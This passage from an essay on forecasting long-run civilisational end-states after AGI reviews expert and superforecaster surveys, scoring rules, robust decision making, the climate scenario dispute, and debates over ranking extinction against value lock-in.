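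They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 13 in 1988, 34 in 1997 | 34 in 1997 |
| Specialists among them | 4 in 1988, 11 in 1997 | 9 |
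| Changes within 25 years | 5 out of 42 questions | 9 out of 40 questions |
| Average Brier score of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score of the others | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The specialists in nuclear weapons did clearly better than the other forecasters. They also beat a formula that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. When they gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the others. But specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. As the horizon lengthened, accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

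*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion paper, measured how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and non-specialists 0.89. Forecasts about borders scored only 0.86 even at five years, so the subject mattered more than the distance in time.

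This is encouraging, but Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. The samples were small, and people spent only about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 per cent of answers were zero. A forecaster of end-states also has no past cases to start from. The results still suggest that knowing how AI works may not help anyone predict whether governments will agree to a pact, just as knowing about border disputes did not help anyone predict borders.

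The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Horizon | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists' answers are more consistent with each other. With a constant yearly risk, an 11 per cent chance over 25 years implies 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37 per cent, over a century, close to their 40 per cent. The other forecasters' 18 per cent implies 55 per cent, but they said 42. Since no nuclear war had happened by 2022, the specialists also have the better record so far. But the two groups almost agree about the full century, so knowing which group is better does not change the long-range estimate.

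The specialists' better record also depends on a nuclear war not having happened. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others. Whoever gives a catastrophe the lowest probability will score best as long as it doesn't occur.

Some forecasters are now trying to predict much further ahead. In Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, 20 professional forecasters and members of the public predicted measures of technology and development over the next hundred years. The last of those questions will not resolve until the next century.

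### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has run four large surveys of AI researchers since 2016. It published the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

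The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 per cent and a quarter were at or above 25 per cent. Some were as high as 100 per cent.

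The median and the mean suit different purposes. The mean, 18 per cent, is the overall chance of disaster if a forecaster adopts the view of one respondent picked at random. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme answers, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are. With answers this far apart, reporting either figure as what "the experts" think would be misleading.

The question is also hard to fit to a list of end-states. An AI that killed everyone and an AI that ruled over a living but powerless humanity would both count, though the second belongs under fixed values if the AI's goals stay the same. The question also has no time limit. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in September 2026, the head of a safety team at Anthropic gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. The median researcher's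 answer was also close to 10 per cent, but the team head's claim is far stronger because it covers only human extinction within ten years.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, one group of researchers gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance. Another group, asked only about disasters due to human inability to control AI, gave 10 per cent. The researchers rated the narrower event as more likely, probably making the same mistake as the professional forecasters who were asked about Poland in 1982.

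Estimates of the chance that the technology arrives at all have a similar problem. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median date by which machines had a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 56 years to do every job, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the size of the gap.

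The forecast date for machines doing every task has also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and now 2042. This pattern suggests that the current estimate may still be too late, though four surveys of different people are weak evidence of a trend.

Survey answers can depend as much on who is asked as on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a talk at Harvard nearly the same question about extinction and disempowerment that 1,321 researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's average answer before the talk was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers. People who attend a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The audience also chose from ranges instead of writing their own numbers, and they answered more than two years later.

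AI Impacts has also asked about the long run itself. In 2016, it asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was to have each of five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers:

| Long-run effect | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| Good on balance | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% |

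These add up to only 80 per cent, because the medians of several answers need not add up to 100. A forecaster who wants a complete set of probabilities from this survey would do better to use the means. Even then, the headings describe how good the future would be, but not what would keep it that way. An extremely good future could come from moral agreement, a wise lock-in or continued openness, so a forecaster can't enter the answers into a table of end-states without also estimating how each end-state would turn out.

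### Forecasters who disagree about AI

People answer a survey once and don't have to defend their answers. To learn more, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 specialists and superforecasters debate their forecasts in a 2022 tournament. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

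The institute later scored the predictions that had come due by 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the more accurate forecasters did not hold noticeably different views about extinction from the rest. As with nuclear war, the short-range record gives no good reason to prefer one side's long-range forecasts.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute put 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics through about eight weeks of structured debate. At the end, the worried group's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The institute also asked about the next thousand years, a rare example of a forecast over centuries. For a broader set of extremely bad outcomes from AI over that period, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent.

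The two groups therefore differed by a factor of more than 150 about this century but by only a third about the millennium. Part of the change comes from the broader set of outcomes. The rest may be because the sceptics expect much the same dangers to arrive more slowly. Or both groups may have lacked relevant knowledge and chosen numbers nearer the middle of the scale, as forecasters of nuclear war may have done at a hundred years. Long-range agreement is reassuring only if people can give similar reasons for it.

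For its 2026 panel, the institute asked about events that can be checked soon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and gave the same chance of reaching 8 hours by 2028. Members of the public expected 3 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching 8 hours by 2037.

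The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach 8 hours in the second half of 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may not have compared their answers. A forecaster can apply checks like this to any set of numbers with different dates, without waiting to see what happens.

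The panel's results also show how easy it is to misread a survey. The institute asked what share of panel members would say, by 2030, that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, as a note under *Introducing LEAP* explains. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average would be 23 per cent, even though they all expected most of the panel to reject that description.

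Experts also disagree widely about questions other than extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it at least an 81 per cent chance, and another quarter gave it no more than 30 per cent. Since experts differ this much about mathematics over fifteen years, we should not expect them to settle the chance that values will be fixed a million years from now.

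### The case against numbers

Some critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think it is better not to give probabilities for such events at all. Their *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) considers three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar cases, but there are no past cases of AI destroying a civilisation. An astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, and they think judgements about AI catastrophe are little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

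A forecaster's good record on common events may not carry over to very rare ones, and we can hardly test whether it does. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance of happening, and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. The probability that none happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, on the first forecaster's estimates and 90 per cent on the second's. If none happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only about two and a half to one, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

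Their argument is mainly about government. They think a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that reasonable people can reject, and they recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A private forecaster can accept this and still use probabilities to organise her own thinking. The argument also applies to low estimates, so a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe is no easier to justify than a 10 per cent chance.

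The philosopher Gregor Betz, who works on climate forecasts, suggests reporting possibilities without probabilities. In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), he distinguishes between what scientists have shown to be possible and what they have merely failed to rule out. An adviser can report both, clearly labelled, without estimating how likely they are. This distinction fits feasibility testing well, since a design that holds up would show that an institution is possible, while an institution described more vaguely would remain among those nobody has ruled out.

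Betz's approach prevents false precision, but over a million years it gives very little guidance. Nobody can rule out extinction, unchecked competition, moral agreement, fixed values or continued openness, so a list of possibilities would contain all of them without indicating which to examine first.

### Choosing without a single forecast

Robust decision making is meant to help people choose a plan without having to agree on probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation explained the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use computers to test a plan in a very large number of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to deal with them. They prefer a plan that does reasonably well in most futures to one that is best in a single expected future.

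One common measure is regret, the difference between how a policy does in some future and how the best policy for that future would have done. Suppose a government must decide what to do about technology that could lock in a regime's values. The table gives invented losses in two possible futures:

| Policy | Nobody attempts a lock-in | Somebody attempts one | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 90 |
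| Require inspections | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Ban the technology | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Inspections have the smallest worst-case regret, although they are not the best policy in either future. The government can therefore choose them without an estimate of how likely an attempt is.

Defenders of probabilities reply that choosing inspections implies a probability anyway. If *p* is the chance of an attempt, the average loss is 5 + 25*p* with inspections, 100*p* with no action and 30 − 20*p* with a ban. A government that wants to minimise its average loss should therefore choose inspections only if *p* is between about 7 and 56 per cent. If it would still choose them after learning that *p* was one in a million, it must care about something besides the average loss.

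Deciding which futures to include also requires a rough judgement of their probability. Leaving out a future in which inspectors themselves seize power has the same effect on the choice about inspections as giving that future a probability of zero. Adding a very strange future in which inspections cause a loss of 1,000 would make inspections look terrible, however unlikely that future was.

This reply shows that people cannot avoid weights, but not that they need precise ones. In this example, a forecaster needs to know only whether *p* is between 7 and 56 per cent, so a range such as 10 to 40 per cent is enough. There is no need to settle whether the true figure is 20 or 25.

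A range does not always settle the decision. If *p* could be anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent, doing nothing would be better at the bottom of the range and inspections would be better at the top. But inspecting when *p* is 1 per cent is only about 4 units worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing when *p* is 40 per cent is 25 units worse than inspecting. A cautious government could therefore reasonably choose inspections without claiming to know where in the range *p* lies.

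Forecasters also need to define what their ranges mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent, which is rough but lets readers know what its scientists are claiming. Muehlhauser found that other forecasters often used such words without defining them, and people understand them very differently. For AI end-states, a forecaster could give a range and explain that she would be surprised if another year of study moved her estimate outside it. The range needs to be narrower than 0 to 100 per cent, which is always safe but gives readers no information.

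### The climate scenario dispute

Climate scientists have tried leaving probabilities out of long-range forecasts. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios differed in population, economic growth and technology, and the panel did not assign probabilities to any of them. The next year, it combined these scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius from 1990 to 2100.

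In *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had not indicated how likely warming of 5.8 degrees was. A government would respond very differently to a 10 per cent chance of it than to a one in a thousand chance. He feared that readers would make their own guesses, which would be worse than the experts'. He also showed that apparently neutral ways of combining the emissions scenarios with the climate models led to different probabilities of dangerous warming.

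Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead work on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what people decide to do, including how they respond to the forecast, unlike a physical quantity that scientists can measure repeatedly. This serious objection also applies to AI. If governments hear that a lock-in is likely, they may act to prevent it. A partial solution is to make the probability conditional, for example on governments adopting no new policies, and to estimate separately how likely they are to adopt some.

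Other scientists soon did what Schneider had expected. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper (2001) gave the emissions scenarios equal weight and calculated a 90 per cent chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9 degrees. Their assumption was clear, so readers could question it. But the result depended partly on how many high and low scenarios the IPCC's modellers had happened to write.

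A decade later, climate modellers adopted four new pathways, each named after the extra energy the atmosphere would trap by 2100. In the highest, RCP8.5, the world would burn far more coal. Because the other three assumed some effort to limit emissions, many scientists and journalists treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more.

In *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the practice of treating the RCP8.5 emissions scenario as business as usual. Researchers had designed RCP8.5 to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Reaching it would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, more than some estimates of all recoverable coal. Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies made about 3 degrees of warming much more likely than the 5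 degrees often associated with RCP8.5. They also urged researchers to attach likelihoods to scenarios.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions*. They found that actual emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of the pathway's total, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. But the pathways had barely separated by 2020, so a close match in those years is weak evidence about coal use in 2090. For the same reason, the accuracy of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 is weak evidence about its endings.

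The people who design the scenarios have since accepted much of this criticism. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, in their plan for the next international comparison of climate models, judge emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor to be implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends in emissions. Very high warming remains possible, because the climate could be more sensitive than expected.

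If the pathways had come with probabilities, readers would have known that the most alarming one was not meant as the expected one. It would also have been easier to see how much each fall in the price of solar power should change the forecast. Probabilities still might not have prevented the misreading, because an expert in 2011 could have overestimated the chance of a coal boom, and readers might have ignored the figure.

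### AI scenarios without probabilities

Recent sets of AI scenarios could be misread in the same way. In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, offers five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many control it. CFG chose them partly because they were varied and thought-provoking, so that policymakers could test plans against them, and gives no percentages. In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science had also described five possible versions of 2030 and stressed that they were not predictions.

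These sets of scenarios are useful for their intended purpose. A ministry can check whether its cybersecurity plans would still work in each scenario, much as analysts do in robust decision making. But a reader would be wrong to assign each of ten scenarios a 10 per cent probability, or to treat the most vivid one as the default.

CFG makes one rough judgement of likelihood when it calls scenarios in which AI does not disrupt society "unlikely", but a reader can't tell whether this means 30 per cent or 3. The scenario names also don't divide the possibilities cleanly. In "Plateau", AI hits technical limits and investors lose interest, but in one of its endings a company then makes a breakthrough and hackers misuse powerful AI on a huge scale. Someone estimating the probability that progress stops would have to include only part of that scenario.

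All ten endings are also set within a few years of the present, so they describe the conditions in which a civilisation might start moving towards an end-state rather than the end-state itself. If a few companies control AI, for example, values could later become fixed, competition could return or governments could break the companies up.

A reader can still add her own weights and revise them as events unfold. Suppose she gave "Plateau" a 20 per cent chance in 2025. In that story, progress has levelled off by late 2026. In reality, Bloomberg reported that September that OpenAI had released a new model called Astra, and that the company's president had hinted it might mark the start of the age of AGI. He has an obvious reason to exaggerate, so she might judge such news to be only four times as likely if progress has not levelled off. Her estimate for "Plateau" should then fall to:

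0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 4) ≈ 0.06

The 20 per cent and the factor of four are invented, and another reader could defend different figures. But if both readers write their figures down, they can see whether they disagree about the scenario or about the news.

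## Ranking the end-states and stating the forecast

A ranking of end-states means little until the forecaster says what it is based on, because the most likely end-state is not always the one that will take up most of the future or the one that people can do most to change.

### Four rankings from one table

Suppose civilisation is certain to be in one of four end-states 1,000 years from now. The figures below are invented. "Value" covers the whole future that follows from each end-state, on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 100. The last column shows how far spending a fixed budget entirely on one end-state could move its probability.

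| End-state | Probability in 1,000 years | Average length | Value | Change the budget could make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked competition | 45% | 10,000 years | 4 | 0.2 points less |
| Fixed values | 30% | 1 million years | 10 | 0.3 points more |
| Extinction | 20% | For ever | 0 | 0.5 points less |
| Moral agreement | 5% | 200,000 years | 80 | 0.05 points more |

Competition is the most likely end-state, but fixed values rank first by share of future time. We calculate this ranking by multiplying each end-state's probability by its average length, which gives 300,000 years for fixed values (0.3 × 1,000,000), 10,000 for moral agreement and 4,500 for competition. Because extinction lasts for ever, the ranking includes only the years in which civilisation exists. It also leaves out whatever follows each end-state.

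Moral agreement ranks first when we multiply each end-state's probability by its value, with 0.05 × 80 = 4. We find what the budget could achieve by multiplying the change in an end-state's probability by the gap between its value and the average value of the others. The average value if humanity survives is 11, so cutting the chance of extinction by half a percentage point gains 0.005 × 11 = 0.055.

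| End-state | Probability | Share of civilised time | Probability × value | Gain from the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked competition | **45%** | 1% | 1.8 | 0.017 |
| Fixed values | 30% | **95%** | 3 | 0.005 |
| Extinction | 20% | None | 0 | **0.055** |
| Moral agreement | 5% | 3% | **4** | 0.037 |

A different end-state ranks first in each column, and only the first column is a forecast for a date. People often confuse that forecast with probability times value. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher quoted in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics* series, argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. The arithmetic is right, and it explains how moral agreement can rank first on probability times value. But agreement is still very unlikely, at 5 per cent, and its rank depends on a guess that its value is 80. If the value were below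 60, fixed values would overtake it.

The gains in the last column also leave out work that improves an end-state without making it more or less likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, gives a formula that includes both kinds of work. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do. With *b* for the baseline and *x* for the action, the gain is:

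(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

If extinction is the only catastrophe in our example, *P* starts at 0.8 and *K* at 11. Suppose the same budget could instead raise the value of the fixed-values end-state from 10 to 10.2, perhaps by getting a fairer constitution adopted. *K* would rise to 11.075, for a gain of 0.8 × 0.075, or 0.06. That is slightly more than the gain from reducing extinction, even though the probabilities in the table stay the same.

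### Testing a ranking

In the earlier example, lock-in took up 98 per cent of the long run because it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of ending each year. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, lock-in's share falls to 4 per cent and competition's rises from 2 to 87 per cent. Their shares are equal when lock-in lasts 20,000 years on average, since 0.0005 × 20,000 and 0.001 × 10,000 both equal 10.

A forecaster can find the tying point for every estimate in the same way and compare it with the range she considers believable. The ranges here are invented too:

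| Estimate | Figure used | Figure for a tie | Believable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of entering competition | 0.1% | 5% | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Average length of competition | 10,000 years | 500,000 years | 2,000 to 50,000 years |
| Yearly chance of entering lock-in | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.01% to 0.25% |
| Average length of lock-in | 1 million years | 20,000 years | 1,000 to 10 million years |

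Any one estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 to produce a tie. Only the length of lock-in is uncertain enough for that, so the forecaster would learn more from asking how an AI-run regime might fail than from refining the estimated chance that competition begins.

For a forecast 1,000 years ahead, she should instead spend the hour finding out more about who might attempt a lock-in and how soon. If lock-in lasts a million years on average, competition has a probability of 49 per cent at that point and lock-in 26 per cent. If lock-in lasts only 1,000 years on average, the figures are 53 and 16 per cent. Competition is more likely in both cases, but roughly doubling the entry rate of lock-in would make them about equally likely.

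Changing one estimate at a time can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Suppose competition has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of starting and lasts 50,000 years, while lock-in has a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of starting and still lasts a million years. Competition then scores 250 and lock-in 100. Each estimate is within its range, but together they reverse the ranking.

Ranking by ranges deals with this by placing one end-state above another only if that order holds for every believable combination of estimates. In our example, the forecaster can't say whether competition or lock-in will take up more of the long run, but she can say that competition is more likely after 1,000 years, however long lock-in lasts, provided the other three figures are right. Her list will leave some end-states unranked against each other, which is better than an order that depends on a guess.

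Two end-states can sometimes be ranked even when their probability ranges overlap. Suppose the chance of AGI is between 20 and 80 per cent. If AGI arrives, fixed values have a 30 per cent chance and moral agreement has a 10 per cent chance, and neither can happen without AGI. The overall probability is then 6 to 24 per cent for fixed values and 2 to 8 per cent for moral agreement. These ranges overlap, but fixed values are always three times as likely, because both probabilities change in proportion to the chance of AGI.

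### How MacAskill ranks

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill compares two goals, surviving this century and making the future better if we do survive. For illustration, he assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, which is close to his own view. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future perfect would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, 36 times as much.

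The ratio is very sensitive to both inputs. It rises to 361 if survival has a 95 per cent chance and the surviving future is worth 5 per cent, and to 9,801 if those figures are 99 and 1 per cent. MacAskill concludes that better estimates of both would be very valuable for setting priorities. The ranking is much less sensitive, because survival offers the larger possible gain only if its probability is lower than the fraction of value that a surviving future achieves.

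But nobody can guarantee survival or make every future perfect, so the 36 to 1 ratio compares the sizes of the problems, not what people could achieve with a given budget. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that it's hard to make progress on better futures. He therefore claims only that the two goals are roughly similar priorities.

His estimate for Forethought that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century is a different kind of claim again. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average, so a fall means that events this century will settle part of what is now uncertain. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The expected variance falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely, but also if this century is certain to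 move the odds to about 79 to 21 in favor of one outcome or the other. The estimate is compatible with both, so it does not imply a one-in-three chance of lock-in.

Besides extinction and AI takeover, the events he has in mind include institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. For any of these to be worth working on, he adds, its effects must depend on choices that could have gone differently, last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and change the future's expected value in a way we can predict. A large fall in variance would meet the first two conditions but not the third. We might know that a century will be decisive but have no idea which of its possible outcomes is better.

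In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill gave a less than 1 per cent chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50 per cent chance that one meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. The first figure is low partly because he expects that AI would settle space even if it took over from humans. The gap between the two probabilities also exaggerates the difference in importance. A 50 per cent chance of an event that changes the future's value by 2 per cent on average matters as much as a 1 per cent chance of losing everything.

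### Whether to put extinction first

Nick Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok, under which people trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Extinction is one such catastrophe, and a permanent worldwide tyranny could be another.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that following Maxipok could do harm. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A world government would remove that risk but make the future 5 per cent worse for ever by locking in authoritarian control. If survival without that control is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without the world government (0.99 × 100) and 95 with it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government because it removes the risk of extinction.

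The rule would be safe if nearly all likely futures were either close to the best or close to worthless. A future that was 5 per cent worse would then hardly ever be on offer. The paper considers three arguments for this view, which it calls Dichotomy:

- Any society good enough to survive might gradually improve until it was nearly ideal. But the doubts about moral agreement apply here too.
- Value might have an upper limit that most decent societies would almost reach. But suffering seems to have no such limit, so surviving futures could still range from excellent to appalling.
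- The best use of resources might be so much better than any other that everything else counts for almost nothing. The paper leaves open whether this is true.

One argument for the last of these confuses the possible with the likely. The argument is that almost every likely use of resources will be worthless because almost every way of arranging matter is worthless. The paper points out that almost every way of arranging matter also fails to produce a working car, yet General Motors regularly makes cars because it is trying to.

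Even if the best use of resources is enormously better than the rest, different groups might divide the resources. If half went to the best use, the future would achieve about half its possible value. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, replied that dividing space among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy instead. Good and bad territories would average out, so nearly all surviving futures would have a similar total value, and surviving until the division would matter most. This argument works only if the groups' values vary independently. If they all inherit the values of whoever launches the first ships, the average could still be almost anything.

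Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment that Bostrom meant Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one case where it fails does not refute it. A critic would have to show that some other rule gives better results in practice. He also finds a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible, in which most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes leave less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already recommend preventing them. If he is right, much of the disagreement is about which outcomes count as catastrophes.

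The case for ranking extinction first is that its effects last. Michelle Hutchinson finds it very hard to believe that anyone can predictably affect the world trillions of years from now, since the effects of most actions "wash out" within years or centuries. Extinction seems to be an exception because nobody recovers from it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen made a similar point in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), which Toby Tremlett ran on the EA Forum. Mogensen thought extinction this century at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he had not considered the question much. MacAskill thought lock-in quite a bit more likely.

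Hutchinson acknowledges a gap in this argument. Although extinction is permanent, preventing it this decade does not guarantee long-term survival, because humanity could die out a few decades later. Ben Millwood pointed out in reply to her that preventing extinction has a huge long-term effect only if the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. People usually expect space settlement to reduce the risk this way, but Millwood adds that it might also preserve the settlers' ideas and institutions. Humanity could still survive even if its values did not last, but anyone making the argument would have to explain why the two should be treated differently.

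*Beyond Existential Risk* adds that the wash-out argument supports a narrower rule than Maxipok. If only the existence of civilisation has lasting effects, preventing an AI takeover has no lasting effect, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Someone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future must believe that civilisations differ predictably in value. That belief also allows for lasting differences between futures that humans control.

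A commenter on *Against Maxipok* gave a more practical reason to put survival first, arguing that the United States, China and Russia could more easily agree not to destroy the world than on which values to lock in. MacAskill accepts that survival has far more support, but he thinks this leaves less for an extra person to do. He notes that the American government values a life at about $10 million when it makes safety rules. At that price, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for small risks is much of a guide to extinction.

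Putting extinction first is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks that lock-ins rarely last and that the risk of extinction will one day be very low. This ranking is not a forecast that extinction is the most likely end-state, and many people who prioritize extinction think survival is far more likely.

### A form for the final statement

A published forecast should let readers see which claim concerns feasibility and which concerns probability. Here is a completed form for fixed values, again with invented figures:

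| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Definition | One power, or a pact between powers, keeps civilisation's main goals steady |
| Condition | AGI arrives by 2100, and civilisation survives to the horizon |
| Horizon | 1,000 years after AGI arrives |
| Feasibility claim | If most of the great powers tried, they would have a 50 to 90 per cent chance of success |
| Probability range | 7 to 44 per cent |
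| Entry rate | 0.02 to 0.1 per cent a year |
| Persistence | 1,000 to 1 million years on average |
| What would change it | Up: rivals sign an AI treaty that they can verify. Down: the goals of AI systems drift in long tests despite every safeguard |

If competition behaves as in the earlier example, the probability ranges from 7 per cent, with the lowest entry rate and shortest persistence, to 44 per cent, with the highest entry rate and longest persistence. The entry rate already counts only attempts that succeed, so the calculation doesn't need a separate factor for feasibility.

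An unconditional figure also depends on how likely the condition is to be met. If that chance is 70 per cent, and fixed values are impossible otherwise, the range becomes 5 to 31 per cent. Nobody alive today will be able to score this forecast, but people could check within decades whether any of the events in the last row had happened.

### Signs that "could" has become "will"

Several signs suggest that a forecast has moved from a feasible outcome to a probable one without enough evidence:

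- The summary drops an "if" that appears in the main text, such as "if AGI arrives" or "if the great powers agree".
- The evidence shows that an attempt would succeed, but nothing shows that anyone would make one.
- There is no date, so a small yearly chance can justify almost any conclusion.
- The rival end-states have no probabilities, or the probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent.
- A small chance of enormous stakes appears early on, and later passages treat the outcome as the expected one.
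- The chance that some set of values lasts becomes the chance that one particular set does.

MacAskill writes near the beginning of his essay on path-dependence that he is not confident the decisive events will occur, but a later heading reads "Persistent path-dependence is likely, soon". The essay goes beyond feasibility by giving a date, citing a forecast for AGI, and explaining why rulers would want to entrench themselves. But it gives no probability that powerful people would attempt a lasting lock-in, and its historical examples are mostly of rulers who succeeded in suppressing their rivals, at least for a time. "Likely" therefore rests partly on a judgement that readers cannot check. They would need a range for the chance of an attempt to compare his estimate with their own.
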